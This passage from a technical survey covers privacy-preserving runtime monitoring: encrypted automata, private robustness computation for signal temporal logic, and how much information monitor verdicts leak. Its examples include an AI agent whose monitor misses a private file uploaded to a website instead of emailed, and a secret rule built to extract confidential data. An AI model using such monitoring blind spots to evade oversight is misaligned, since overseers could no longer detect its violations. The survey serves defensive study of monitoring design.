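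4. The entry for the starting state is now the verdict on the trace so far, and the server sends it to the System.
5. At long intervals, the server bootstraps all the entries. In the experiments, the interval was 30,000 bits.

One example is the rule that an agent must not send messages in two consecutive rounds. The automaton has a starting state A, a state B that records a message in the last round, and a state V for a violation. Two messages in a row are the same pattern in reverse, so the reversed automaton is identical. The table shows the entries, which the server sees only in encrypted form.

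| Message sent? | Entry for A (the verdict) | Entry for B | Entry for V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The entry for B shows whether one more message would cause a violation. In the last round, a message arrives while this entry is 1, so the verdict becomes 1.

The other algorithm, *BLOCK*, keeps the original automaton and cuts the data into blocks of fixed length:

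1. The server waits for a complete block.
2. It works backwards through the block. For every state the automaton might be in at the start of the block, it computes the encrypted state at the end and the verdict.
3. It converts the encrypted current state, which it has from the previous block, into choosing bits. This is the slow step.
4. It uses these bits to pick the result that belongs to the current state.

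Longer blocks need fewer conversions per bit but delay the verdict.

REVERSE is faster when the reversed automaton is small, but reversing can make an automaton much larger. For example, an automaton for a rule against reading a private file in the tenth round needs only 12 states, because it counts to ten. The reversed automaton for the same rule needs 1,024, because it can't identify the tenth round until it reaches the beginning. Reversing can also make an automaton much smaller, and for the longest formulas REVERSE has the better theoretical limit.

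### The glucose experiments

Banno and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The system sent one nine-bit reading a minute to the server, a 32-core workstation. The times in the table are averages per reading.

| Rule for the glucose level | States | States when reversed | REVERSE (ms) | BLOCK (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 70 from minute 100 to 700 | 10,524 | 2,712,974 | 22,221 | 184 |
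| At most 350 from minute 100 to 700 | 11,126 | 2,885,376 | 23,627 | 182 |
| At most 200 from minute 600 to 700 | 7,026 | Out of memory | – | 49 |
| Always between about 70 and 180 | 21 | 20 | 2.2 | 173 |
| Back above about 60 within 25 minutes | 237 | 237 | 4.2 | 206 |
| Back below about 200 within 25 minutes | 390 | 390 | 5.4 | 207 |

The first three rules count minutes from the start, which is harder to do backwards than forwards. For the first two, REVERSE took over 100 times as long as BLOCK and used more than 40 gigabytes of memory. For the last three, REVERSE was about 40 to 80 times faster than BLOCK. BLOCK took about as long with 10,000 states as with 21 because it considers only the states the automaton could have reached at that point, and there were never more than 27 of these.

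Every combination that fitted into memory kept up with one reading a minute. The patient's device has to encrypt each reading. This took 0.04 seconds on one small single-board computer and 1.5 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, which lacks hardware support for encryption.

### Ten hours for doors, a million years for locks

Henzinger and colleagues estimate that this method would need about 10 hours per event for their rule about 10 office doors and 10^6 years for the rule about 300 locks. They did not run these tests, but assumed that the time grows in proportion to the size of the smallest automaton for each rule, which is at least 2^32 states for the doors and 2^300 for the locks. The second glucose rule took about 24 seconds with 2.9 million reversed states. An automaton with 2^32 states is about 1,500 times larger, which gives the 10 hours. The same calculation gives more than 10^77 years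 for the locks, so the published figure seems to be a mistake, though the method is impractical for that rule at either figure.

The estimate for the doors is very uncertain. The rule depends only on how many more employees of type A than of type B are inside, so about 2^16 states would be enough between rounds if the 16-bit counts never overflow. But each report from the doors has 640 bits instead of nine, and the automaton needs extra states while it reads them.

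The estimate for the locks comes from putting the whole rule into one automaton, not from a limit of homomorphic encryption. The rule consists of 300 independent checks, so the server could run 300 tiny automata and combine their encrypted verdicts. It could also evaluate the rule's circuit gate by gate. At roughly 10 milliseconds per gate, a typical speed for TFHE, the 5,700 gates would take about a minute, compared with 20 seconds for the Hidden Specification Protocol.

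### Rules that need arithmetic

Multiplying two 16-bit numbers in TFHE takes more than a few seconds. That is too slow for checks such as whether a car is keeping a safe distance, which depends on the squares of both cars' speeds. Waga and colleagues therefore add a second scheme, CKKS, which is fast at adding and multiplying approximate real numbers but can't make comparisons.

Their rules use *signal temporal logic*, in which inequalities between numbers replace true-or-false events. For each inequality, the server computes the difference between the two sides in CKKS. It then converts the sign of the result into an encrypted TFHE bit and feeds it to the automaton, using REVERSE or BLOCK. The conversion takes most of the running time. Waga and colleagues cut the total by about 30 per cent by using the known range of the signals, which lets the server process only the first 24 of 64 bits.

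The automata also become smaller because they read one bit per inequality instead of nine bits per reading. The first glucose rule shrinks from 10,524 states to 703, but it runs more slowly, taking 323 milliseconds per reading with BLOCK compared with 102 for the older method on the same machine. However, the server can now handle rules that were previously too large, such as one against glucose staying below 70 for three hours.

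For the rule about safe driving, REVERSE took 511 milliseconds to process each reading. Waga and colleagues consider this acceptable for warning drivers because it is close to human reaction time. But their simulated cars sent a reading every 500 milliseconds, so the server would fall behind by more than a second every minute unless it ran on a slightly faster machine.

### What the papers claim about malicious parties

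Banno and colleagues assume that the System may deviate from the protocol in any way to learn the rule, but that the server is semi-honest. They leave protection against a malicious server for future work. It would need further tools, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why.

The System has the secret key, so it can measure the noise in each verdict, and that noise depends on the operations the server performed. The server therefore randomises the verdict before sending it. The theorem's claim about the System assumes that the remaining noise reveals nothing about the rule and that the System generates its public key honestly. Banno and colleagues omit the formal proof.

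Waga and colleagues list which data stays private but prove only that their algorithm gives correct verdicts. They also note that the encryption settings may reveal a limit on how many multiplications the rule performs in sequence. Karimi and colleagues describe the methods in both papers as secure against malicious adversaries, which is more than either paper claims.

### Who holds the key

Whoever holds the secret key can decrypt the outputs as well as the verdict, so the key has to stay with the System. This is harmless when the System wants the check for its own benefit. A patient has no reason to ignore a warning about low glucose, and a company could use the method to get warnings about its own AI agent from a vendor with a secret rule. But if a bank decrypts a 1 and reports a 0 to the regulator, the regulator can't detect the false report.

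Henzinger and colleagues write that nobody could modify the protocol to give the server the verdict without also revealing the outputs. This seems too strong. In each round, the server could draw two random passwords, one for "pass" and one for "violation", and use the encrypted verdict to select one. The System would decrypt the selected password and send it back, and the server would learn the verdict. A System that had violated the rule would never see the password for "pass". This would require at least one more slow conversion per round, and it would work only if the keys were generated honestly. The System would also have to trust the server to select the password using the verdict and not the System's private data.

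The secret key could also go to a third party. In an example by Waga and colleagues, cars encrypt their positions with a public key, and a digital road sign with the secret key decrypts the verdict and warns the driver. A regulator could hold the secret key instead if a separate company ran the server. The regulator would then read the verdicts directly, but it could also read every output if it obtained the encrypted data from the company.

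## Reporting how close a system came to a violation

A one-bit verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a run that never came close to a violation. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos point out in *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (2014) that the difference can affect what a supervisor should do. Their example is a drone that has to reach 600 feet within five minutes of a take-off command. If it is 10 feet short with a minute to go, it will probably make it, but if it is 100 feet short, success depends on how fast it can climb.

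Robustness expresses this margin as a number. It is positive if the trace satisfies the rule and negative if the trace violates it. For the agent with a spending limit of 10 dollars, a total of 9 dollars gives a robustness of 1, and a total of 13 gives −3. The rule about the private file involves only events, so it has no margin. Robustness is therefore most useful for rules about quantities, though the Monitor also learns more about the trace from a number than it would from a single bit.

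Testers use robustness to search for bugs because a result of "pass" alone gives them no hint about what to try next. If the robustness falls from 5 to 2, they know that their latest change to the input brought the system closer to a violation. Koll and colleagues have developed private versions of both the robustness calculation and the search. In their setting, the System is the designer and the Monitor is the outside testing company.

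### The max/min rules

Koll and colleagues write rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes how numbers may change over time. A trace is a list of samples, each with a value x and a time. The simplest formulas compare a value with a constant, and larger formulas combine these as follows.

| Formula | Robustness at the current sample |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| NOT φ | The robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
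| φ AND ψ | The smaller of the two |
| φ OR ψ | The larger of the two |
| Always[a,b] φ | The smallest value of φ between a and b time units from now |
| Eventually[a,b] φ | The largest value of φ in the same window |

The margin for AND is the smaller of its two parts' values because both parts have to hold, and the margin for OR is the larger because one part is enough.

The formula φ Until[a,b] ψ means that ψ holds at some sample j in the window and φ holds at every sample from now until just before j. To compute its robustness, we take each j in the window and find the smallest of the robustness values of ψ at j and φ at every sample from now until just before j. The formula's robustness is the largest of these results.

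In an example that Koll and colleagues work through, the values are 3, 11, −2 and −3 at times 0, 5, 7 and 10. The formula is

(x ≥ 0) Until[4,9] NOT (x ≥ 10)

| Time | x | x ≥ 0 | NOT (x ≥ 10) | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | −1 | −2 |
| 7 | −2 | −2 | 12 | −∞ |
| 10 | −3 | −3 | 13 | −∞ |

The robustness of the trace is the value at time 0:

1. The window from 4 to 9 contains the samples at times 5 and 7.
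2. For time 5, we take the smaller of −1 (the second condition at time 5) and 3 (the first condition at time 0). This gives −1.
3. For time 7, we take the smallest of 12 (the second condition at time 7) and 3 and 11 (the first condition at times 0 and 5). This gives 3.
4. The larger result is 3.

The margin comes from the first sample, which is only 3 above the limit of 0. The trace would still satisfy the formula if every value changed by less than 3. But the calculation uses only the samples, so it would miss a dip below 0 at time 6.

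The standard algorithm, DP-TaLiRo, fills in this table from the last row to the first and from the smallest formulas to the largest. In the last two rows, the window contains no samples, so the formula cannot be satisfied and its value is −∞.

### Why the computation cannot branch on secrets

The Hidden Specification Protocol encodes the rule in a circuit whose wiring is secret. *Monitoring in the Dark*, by Koll and colleagues, instead uses one public circuit that works like an interpreter for all STL formulas up to a certain size. The System supplies the trace, the Monitor supplies the formula as a list of operators and constants, and both learn the robustness.

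An ordinary interpreter looks at each operator and runs the matching piece of code. A private one cannot do this, because anyone who saw which piece ran would learn the operator. Instead, it computes the results for all the operators and selects one with a secret bit. If the AND result is p, the OR result is q, and b is 1 for AND and 0 for OR, the selected value is

b · p + (1 − b) · q

Both results cost time, although the computation uses only one of them.

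Loops have the same problem. In the example, an ordinary program would loop over only the two samples between times 4 and 9, and the number of steps would reveal something about the secret interval. A private program has to go through all the later samples and use secret bits to exclude those outside the window. For 250 samples and a formula with seven operators, this takes about 220,000 steps for Until alone.

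The inputs also need a fixed size, because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires. The parties agree on a trace length and a formula depth, the number of levels in the formula's tree. The example has two levels, with Until above the two comparisons. A four-level tree has room for 15 nodes, and each further level roughly doubles this number.

The Monitor can pad a smaller formula without changing its robustness. For example, it can replace x ≥ 0 with (x ≥ 0) AND true. AND takes the smaller of the two robustness values, and "true" has a robustness of +∞, so the result is still the robustness of x ≥ 0. The System then learns only the maximum depth. Padding a trace needs more care, because an invented sample could fall inside a window and change the result.

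### The 2025 version with garbled circuits

Koll and colleagues wrote the algorithm in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and used software to convert it into gates. The circuit stores values between clock cycles, so it can reuse the same gates, but the System has to garble them again for each cycle.

A check took about one second for a trace of 10 samples and a formula of depth 3. A trace of 500 samples and a formula of depth 4 needed about one gigabyte of memory. Generating the circuits for the longest traces took nearly a week, but the parties only have to do this once for each input size. The circuit for 200 samples and depth 4 had over two million wires, while the largest benchmark in a recent paper on hardware for garbled circuits had just under 12,500.

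Judging by the algorithm, the running time should grow no faster than the cube of the trace length, because the circuit grows in proportion to that length and the number of clock cycles grows at most with its square. Koll and colleagues instead describe the growth as exponential in the trace length, based on a fitted curve. The running time does grow exponentially with the depth of the formula.

The prototype also leaks some information about the formula, because some formulas need more clock cycles than others. Koll and colleagues say that an industrial version would always run for the same number of cycles. They consider the method practical for most testing with traces of fewer than 200 samples. For monitoring a system while it runs, they consider it practical only for simple formulas and traces of up to about 50 samples.

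### The 2026 version with arithmetic circuits

In a paper at the FMCAD conference in October 2026, Koll and colleagues replaced the garbled circuit with an arithmetic one. The System and the Monitor each hold one share of every number, much as the computers of a distributed Monitor do. The two parties run a semi-honest version of the MASCOT protocol, which uses Beaver triples to multiply.

Additions are again fast and comparisons slow, and computing robustness takes almost nothing but comparisons. The researchers therefore reorganised the table so that the parties can fill many cells at once. They also deleted the special code for Always and Eventually. Such shortcuts speed up an ordinary program, but a private program has to compute the extra cases for every cell.

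Their larger change was a new definition, *semi-linear* robustness, which replaces some of the comparisons with averages:

- For x ≥ c, the value is x − c, or 0 if this is negative.
- For OR, it is the average of the two values instead of the larger one.
- For AND, it is still the smaller value.
- For Until, it is the average over the samples in the window instead of the largest result.

In the example, the result for time 5 becomes 0 instead of −1, and the result for time 7 is still 3. The semi-linear robustness is their average, 1.5. Koll and colleagues prove that whenever the usual robustness is positive, the new value is also positive and no larger. In all other cases, the new value is 0. A violation therefore never counts as a pass, but the new value can't show how serious the violation was.

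The new definition also distorts some margins. For an Always formula that starts now, it divides the margin at the first sample by 1, the margin at the second by 2 and so on, and then takes the smallest result. A value that stays 10 above its lower limit for 250 samples therefore gets a robustness of 0.04. A near miss with a margin of 1 at the second sample would count as 0.5, so the search could rank it behind a comfortable margin near the end.

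Koll and colleagues tested the protocol on altitude data from small drones, using five formulas of depth 4. They also tried a restricted version in which every timed operator covers the whole remaining trace. This version doesn't need to check windows, but it can't express deadlines such as "within five seconds". The table shows the results for 250 samples.

| Version | Seconds per check | Memory |
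|---|---|---|
| All formulas, usual robustness | 1.59 | 1.9 GB |
| All formulas, semi-linear robustness | 1.25 | 1.3 GB |
| No deadlines, usual robustness | 0.13 | About 46 MB |

The running time no longer depends on the formula, so it doesn't leak information about the formula. The new protocol is much faster than the old one, but checking 250 samples with windows takes more memory than the old protocol needed for 500.

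The times in the table leave out two phases that don't need the private inputs. The first is setup, which took 9.31 seconds with the usual robustness and 6.42 with the semi-linear one, but it can run while the System simulates its design. The second prepares the triples, and every check needs new ones. For 250 samples, this came to about 4.2 gigabytes per check, so a search with 1,000 tests would need about 4 terabytes.

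A real network would also slow the protocol down. Both parties ran on one laptop, where messages arrive almost immediately. In each check, they exchanged about 227 megabytes after the preparation, which would take 18 seconds over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Message delays could add even more time. According to the researchers' analysis, the number of consecutive steps grows with the square of the trace length. For 250 samples, this probably means around 30,000 steps, which would take ten minutes at 20 milliseconds each. The version without deadlines avoids most of this delay because its number of consecutive steps grows only in proportion to the trace length.

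### Does privacy make bugs harder to find?

Calculating the usual robustness privately gives the search the same numbers as calculating it openly, apart from rounding, so only the semi-linear version could change which bugs the search finds. Koll and colleagues compared the two definitions on simulations of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16 fighter jet, with three formulas for each. They ran 100 searches for each combination of definition and formula, using simulated annealing, which tries random changes and tends to keep those that lower the robustness.

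The searches did not differ statistically significantly in how often they found a violation. The smallest of the twelve p-values was 0.066, which is about what chance alone would produce among twelve comparisons. The semi-linear searches did not settle on a minimum significantly later either.

This is reasonable evidence against a large loss, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. With 100 searches on each side, the test would usually miss a drop in the success rate from 70 to 60 per cent. Koll and colleagues also chose formulas that the usual method could violate in 55 to 90 per cent of searches, so the results provide little evidence about rare bugs.

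### Hiding the robustness from both parties

In both monitoring protocols, the System and the Monitor learn the robustness of every trace. They don't need to know it during a search, because only the procedure that picks the next test uses it. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing* (Koll et al., 2026) therefore runs this procedure inside the secure computation as well.

The search remembers one earlier input, the *anchor*. Each iteration works as follows:

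1. The System runs its design on the current test input, and the parties compute shares of the robustness. Neither sees the number.
2. The secure computation decides whether this input becomes the new anchor. It always does if its robustness is lower than the old anchor's. Otherwise, this happens with probability e^((r − γ)/τ), where r is the anchor's robustness, γ is the new robustness and τ is a public "temperature".
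3. The Monitor supplies a random direction. The secure computation draws a line through the anchor in this direction and picks a random point on it within the allowed range of inputs.
4. The System alone learns this point, which is the next test.

For example, if the anchor has a robustness of 3, the new input has a robustness of 5 and the temperature is 2, the new input replaces the anchor with probability e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. As the temperature falls, the search accepts fewer inputs with higher robustness than the anchor.

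| Who can see it | Data |
|---|---|
| Both | Temperatures and the allowed range of inputs |
| System only | Test inputs and output traces |
| Monitor only | The formula |
| Neither | The anchor and both robustness values |

The parties also keep the second step's decision secret, because it would often show which of the two robustness values was lower. Some information probably still leaks, though. The tests tend to cluster around the anchor, so the System could estimate the anchor's position from a long series of them. If the search stops at the first violation, the parties can also tell that every earlier test passed.

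For inputs with up to 100 dimensions, choosing a test took less than 80 milliseconds, and less than six times as long as without cryptography. These figures exclude the robustness check, which takes far longer for traces of any length. The factor of six also understates the overhead of cryptography, because the version without it was a simple Python program that seems to have needed around 13 milliseconds. A compiled program would probably take well under a millisecond. But many simulations run for minutes or hours, so 80 milliseconds would hardly matter.

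### From finished traces to running systems

All of these protocols check a finished trace, because the algorithm starts with the last sample, which a running system has not produced yet. Karimi and colleagues also criticise the 2025 version for requiring the parties to fix the trace length in advance. The System and the Monitor could run a new check after every round, but they would repeat nearly all of the work each time.

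To check round by round, we first need to define robustness for an incomplete trace. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, use an interval that contains every value the robustness could still take. Suppose x in the earlier example always lies between −20 and 20 and the sampling times are known.

| Latest sample | Lowest possible robustness | Highest possible robustness | Verdict |
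|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 at time 0 | −10 | 3 | Unknown |
| x = 11 at time 5 | −1 | 3 | Unknown |
| x = −2 at time 7 | 3 | 3 | Satisfied |

The Monitor has the final answer at time 7, without the last sample. While the interval contains both positive and negative values, the verdict has to be "unknown", which *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) also allows. Deshmukh and colleagues found that stopping simulations as soon as the verdict was certain saved 10 to 20 per cent of the time in most cases.

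The protocol would also need to run in limited memory. The automata that Waga and colleagues use for encrypted monitoring already work round by round, but they read only whether each inequality holds, so they lose the margin. Dokhanchi and colleagues instead keep a table that covers a fixed number of past and future samples. The future samples are predicted, so the robustness is an estimate until the real samples arrive. The table's size depends on the formula, so a private version would have to pad it to an agreed maximum.

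Deshmukh and colleagues save time by discarding samples that can no longer be the largest or smallest in a window. A private protocol can't copy this directly, because the number of samples it kept would reveal something about their values. It would have to keep a full window and do more comparisons.

For some rules, rewriting the formula to refer only to the past would help. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) gives a procedure for doing this in a richer logic, where the original rule has to have a deadline. For example, "the door opens within five seconds of the button press" becomes "the door has not stayed shut for five seconds since a button press". The Monitor can check this version from recent samples. Rules about the whole past can be even cheaper. The robustness of "φ has held since ψ last held" needs only one stored number:

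new value = max(ψ now, min(φ now, old value))

This has the same form as the nextstate function in the earlier protocols, with the old value as the specification state. The parties could keep that state as secret shares, as the distributed Monitor of Karimi and colleagues does between rounds and the private search does between tests. Nobody seems to have combined these parts into a round-by-round robustness monitor. Such a monitor would also have to stay active between rounds, because repeating a setup of six to nine seconds each round would make a check every second impossible.

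## What the monitor can infer from the verdicts

The protocols guarantee that the Monitor learns nothing beyond the flags, but they don't limit how much the flags reveal. *Knowledge-Oriented Secure Multiparty Computation* (Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues, 2012) points out that the result of a secure computation may reveal more than the parties are comfortable with, yet almost all earlier research took the function as given, without examining whether it was safe to compute.

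Cryptographers use the term "acceptable leakage" for what an attacker can infer from the output. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) notes that the same leakage occurs when a trusted third party or secure hardware does the computing. The parties can therefore reduce it only by changing the rule, the data or the verdict, not by improving the cryptography.

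### What each party learns

All parties can count the rounds or samples. The table shows what else they learn, assuming that everyone follows the protocol.

| Protocol | The Monitor learns | The System learns |
|---|---|---|
| Open rule (Henzinger and colleagues) | One flag per round | The rule, and the flags if the Monitor replies |
| Secret rule (Henzinger and colleagues) | One flag per round | The number of gates and state bits, and the flags if the Monitor replies |
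| Several computers (Karimi and colleagues) | One flag per round until the first violation | The flags, if the program sends them |
| Encrypted data (Banno and colleagues) | No verdict | The verdicts |
| Private robustness (Koll and colleagues) | One number per trace | The same number and the maximum depth of the formula |
| Private search (Koll and colleagues) | When the search ends | The test inputs and when the search ends |

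In the protocols of Henzinger and colleagues, the Monitor's reply of "proceed" or "terminate" is optional. If the Monitor never replies, a System that doesn't know the rule can't tell whether it has passed, but it also keeps sending data after a violation.

A series of flags also reveals when a violation happened. Waga and colleagues make the timing less precise by updating the verdict only once every B samples, so a violation in the middle of a block is reported at the end of the block. In their protocol only the System sees the verdict, but the same delay would make the timing less precise for a Monitor that saw it.

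### How many bits the flags can carry

We can bound the leakage by counting the possible flag histories. If each flag can be 0 or 1 regardless of the others, T rounds have 2^T possible histories, which can carry up to T bits. A true safety verdict never returns to 0 after a violation. The first violation can happen in any of the T rounds or not at all, so there are only T + 1 possible histories, which carry at most log2(T + 1) bits.

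| Rounds | Freely varying flags | Safety verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 3.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 86,400 (one per second for a day) | 86,400 bits | 16.4 bits |

How much harm a ten-bit leak can do depends on the secret. With T + 1 possible histories, the Monitor's chance of guessing a secret in one attempt can grow by a factor of at most T + 1. After 1,000 rounds, its chance of guessing a random four-digit code could rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10, but a random 128-bit key would still be safe.

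The average leakage is usually much smaller than the bound. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) uses Shannon entropy to measure how uncertain an attacker remains after seeing the output. For a fixed rule, the average drop in uncertainty equals the entropy of the flag history. Suppose a System has a 1 per cent chance of violating the rule at some point in 1,000 rounds, and the violation is equally likely to occur in any round. The safety verdict then reveals about 0.18 bits on average, because a pass was already very likely.

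The lower bound applies only if the flag stays at 1 or the monitoring stops. In both of the main tests by Henzinger and colleagues, the flag can return to 0, although their definition makes a value of 1 permanent. In the office building, a Monitor that continued after the first violation would learn every time the balance between the two types of employee tipped.

### What the flags reveal about the agent

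The rule about the agent and the private file has the same problem. From the round after an unapproved read until someone approves, the flag equals the *send* bit, so the Monitor learns exactly when the agent sends messages. The flag in round 1 is always 0, so the flags from T rounds can reveal up to T − 1 bits. If monitoring stops at the first violation, the flags reveal at most log2(T) bits.

In the three-round example, the flags were 0, 0 and 1. Three rounds of three bits allow 512 traces, and 64 of them produce these flags. In all 64, the agent sent a message in round 3, nobody approved in round 2, and the agent read a private file in round 1 or 2. The Monitor can't infer whether the agent read a file in round 1, round 2 or both.

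A pass can also reveal something, especially to a Monitor that has other information. Suppose the Monitor also runs the mail server and sees the agent send a message in round 3. If the flag is 0, the Monitor knows that the agent had no unapproved read at that point.

### What a secret rule could extract

If the rule is secret, the System cannot tell whether it is really a safety check. Suppose a bank's output has 640 bits and includes the same confidential record in every round. The Monitor could use a rule that counts the rounds and sets the flag to the first bit of the output in round 1, the second bit in round 2 and so on. After 640 rounds, the Monitor would have the whole record.

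The protocol would still count as secure. In the ideal setting, the trusted third party accepts any circuit from the Monitor, so it would release the same 640 bits. The rule would also be easy to disguise, because it needs only about 2,000 NAND gates and 10 bits of state, while the honest rule for 10 office doors has 7,127 gates and 32 bits of state. If the Monitor padded the smaller rule, the System could not tell the two apart.

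Stopping at the first violation makes this attack much slower but doesn't prevent it, because the rule can encode data in the time of the violation. For example, the rule could read the first 10 bits of the record as a number v and raise the flag in round v + 1. Over 1,023 rounds, this reveals all 10 bits, the most the bound allows. The Monitor needs at most 17 minutes if a round takes a second, but may need almost three years if a round takes a day.

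The Monitor could then start again with a rule that reads the next 10 bits. If each round takes one second, 64 runs would extract the whole record in less than 19 hours. A limit on leakage per run therefore gives little protection without a limit on restarts.

Data that changes every round is harder to extract, because the rule can output only one bit of it before it changes. The rule could save some of the data in its state and output it later, but only as much as the state can hold. The System learns the number of state bits during setup, so it can refuse a rule whose memory seems too large for its stated purpose.

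### What a real-valued verdict reveals

A robustness value can reveal much more than a flag. The usual definition uses only differences between samples and constants, changes of sign, and the choice of the largest or smallest value. A finite result is therefore always the distance between one sample and one constant in the formula.

In the earlier example, the samples were 3, 11, −2 and −3, the formula contained the constants 0 and 10, and the robustness was 3. The Monitor knows its formula, so it can conclude that one of the samples is exactly 3 or 7. Here it was the first sample, which is 3. The System, which knows the samples, can conclude that one of the formula's constants is 3 away from one of them, so that constant must be −6, −5, 0, 1, 6, 8 or 14. With a second trace, it could probably shorten this list.

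A tester can extract data directly through the choice of formula. The robustness of x ≥ 0 equals the first sample, and a formula whose time window contains only one later sample can reveal that sample. The 2025 protocol of Koll and colleagues uses 32-bit samples, so a single check can reveal up to 32 bits.

Koll and colleagues' semi-linear definition hides how serious a violation was, but it doesn't stop a tester who chooses a constant at the bottom of the allowed range. Every sample then satisfies the condition, and the result is again the sample minus a known constant.

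The private search avoids the problem by hiding the robustness values from both parties. Koll and colleagues explain this as a precaution in case future adversaries find a way to exploit the values. A regulator can't do the same because it needs the verdict.

### Limiting the verdict

The simplest protection is to stop at the first violation, as the protocol of Karimi and colleagues does. With a secret rule, the System could enforce this without relying on the Monitor's replies. In the Hidden Specification Protocol, the System picks the two flag labels, so it could keep their meaning secret and add a public circuit of about two gates that records whether the flag has ever been 1. The Monitor would read only this recorded verdict, which guarantees the log2(T + 1) bound for any secret rule.

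The Monitor could also receive the verdict less often. If it gets the remembered verdict once every 100 rounds, there are only 11 possible verdict histories over 1,000 rounds, which carry at most 3.5 bits of information. But a violation could go unreported for up to 99 rounds, a delay that matters more for a metro than for a bank.

Another approach is to track what the Monitor could already know. Mardziel and colleagues propose this as *belief tracking*, and *Knowledge inference for optimizing and enforcing secure computations* (Mardziel, Hicks and colleagues) describes ways to compute what a party may know about hidden values. The System could refuse further rounds once the Monitor's estimated knowledge reached an agreed limit. It would have to decide this without using its actual outputs, because otherwise the refusal would reveal something about them. It would also need a good estimate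 of the Monitor's prior knowledge and at least some knowledge of the rule, so this approach fits open rules best.

### Limiting the rule

The parties can agree on a class of permitted rules and let the Monitor secretly pick one, instead of accepting any secret rule. Paus, Sadeghi and Schneider (2009) developed this idea in *Practical Secure Evaluation of Semi-Private Functions*, building circuits from blocks that one party can secretly program, each with one function from a known set. The approach can also save time, since hiding a function completely is slow. Günther, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) present a framework intended to make the approach practical for people without expertise in cryptography.

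For the agent, the public template could be "no X after Y until Z", and the Monitor could secretly assign *read*, *approve* and *send* to the three letters. The System could examine all six possible rules before agreeing. Because the template is public, the Monitor could put this assignment into the secret starting state μ[1] and use the much faster Open Specification Protocol.

The class has to be narrow enough to exclude formulas that reveal the input. The private robustness protocols already restrict the Monitor to formulas of a certain depth, but this doesn't exclude x ≥ 0, which is one of the simplest formulas. *The Impossibility Of Secure Two-Party Classical Computation* (2007) suggests a minimum test. It calls a function *potentially concealing* if neither party can choose an input that reveals the other's input with certainty. The robustness formulas fail this test when applied to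 a single sample. Passing it isn't enough for monitoring, because a rule that reveals little in one round can still reveal a great deal over a thousand rounds.

If the class has no convenient template, the Monitor could prove that its rule belongs to the class without revealing the rule. Work by Dagdelen, Mohassel and Venturi on a related problem, *Rate-Limited Secure Function Evaluation*, suggests how to begin. They consider *oracle attacks*, in which one party repeats a computation with different inputs until it has worked out the other party's fixed input. Their remedy has three steps:

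1. Each party commits to its input, which fixes the input without revealing it.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that it has used this input before, or that a new one wouldn't exceed an agreed number of different inputs.
3. The parties then compute the function on the committed inputs.

In the most private version, the other party learns only whether the limit has been respected. A more efficient version also reveals how many different inputs the monitored party has used so far, and the most efficient version reveals which runs used the same input.

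In monitoring, this could stop the Monitor from starting 64 runs with 64 different rules. It would be less useful for protecting the rule from the System, because a running system has to keep supplying new outputs.

Even with a limit on the number of rules, the Monitor would have to prove something about a rule's content to show that the rule is acceptable. For example, an independent reviewer could read the rule and sign the commitment, and the Monitor could then prove that it is using the signed rule. None of the monitoring protocols includes such a proof, although it seems necessary before a bank could reasonably agree to a secret rule from a Monitor it doesn't trust.

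### Adding noise to the verdict

The parties can also deliberately make the verdict less accurate. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022), a study of average salary computations, describes distorting the result to balance accuracy against privacy. The best-known standard for such distortion is *differential privacy*. It requires that changing one item of data, such as one customer's payment, changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy.

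For a single flag, the secure computation could reverse the verdict with probability p, which gives ε = ln((1 − p)/p). The table shows the downside if it does so independently in every round.

| Chance of a wrong flag | ε for one flag | Largest factor, e^ε | False alarms in 1,000 clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.9% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 269 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 9 | 100 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 | 1 |

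A violation that appears in only one round goes unreported with the same probability. With ε = 1, a common choice, the Monitor would miss more than a quarter of such violations and get hundreds of false alarms. A System could also dismiss any real violation as noise.

Privacy also weakens when one event affects several flags, because the values of ε add up. If the agent reads a private file and nobody approves for 10 rounds, that read can affect 10 flags. With ε = 1 for each flag, the total is 10, so the read can change the probability of a given sequence of flags by a factor of up to about 22,000.

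Differential privacy hides the effect of any single event, but a safety monitor often has to detect a single event. If one forbidden message from the agent is a violation, noise that hides whether the agent sent it also prevents the monitor from detecting the violation.

Noise works better for rules about large totals. Suppose a bank may process at most 100,000 payments of a certain kind, and the aim is to hide whether any particular payment took place. The standard AboveThreshold method adds noise to both the limit and the running count, and stops at the first count that seems too high. Its total ε doesn't grow with the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds and ε = 1, the standard guarantee is that, with 95 per cent probability, it makes mistakes only on counts within about 85 payments of the limit. That error hardly matters for a limit of 100,000, but it would make a limit of 10 meaningless.

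### What the monitor cannot detect

The Monitor observes the System only through σ[r]. If two runs produce the same trace, every rule gives them the same flags, even if the runs differed in other ways. In the office building, the trace records only who enters and leaves through the doors, so it omits an employee who climbs through a window. Similarly, if the software used by the agent's owner counts only emails as *send*, the flag stays at 0 when the agent uploads the private file to a website.

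The monitor can also miss a violation that begins and ends within a single round. A bank that reports its balance every evening could break a minimum-balance rule at noon and comply again by evening. The System can reveal such violations by reporting the day's lowest balance, but only if someone has anticipated the problem.

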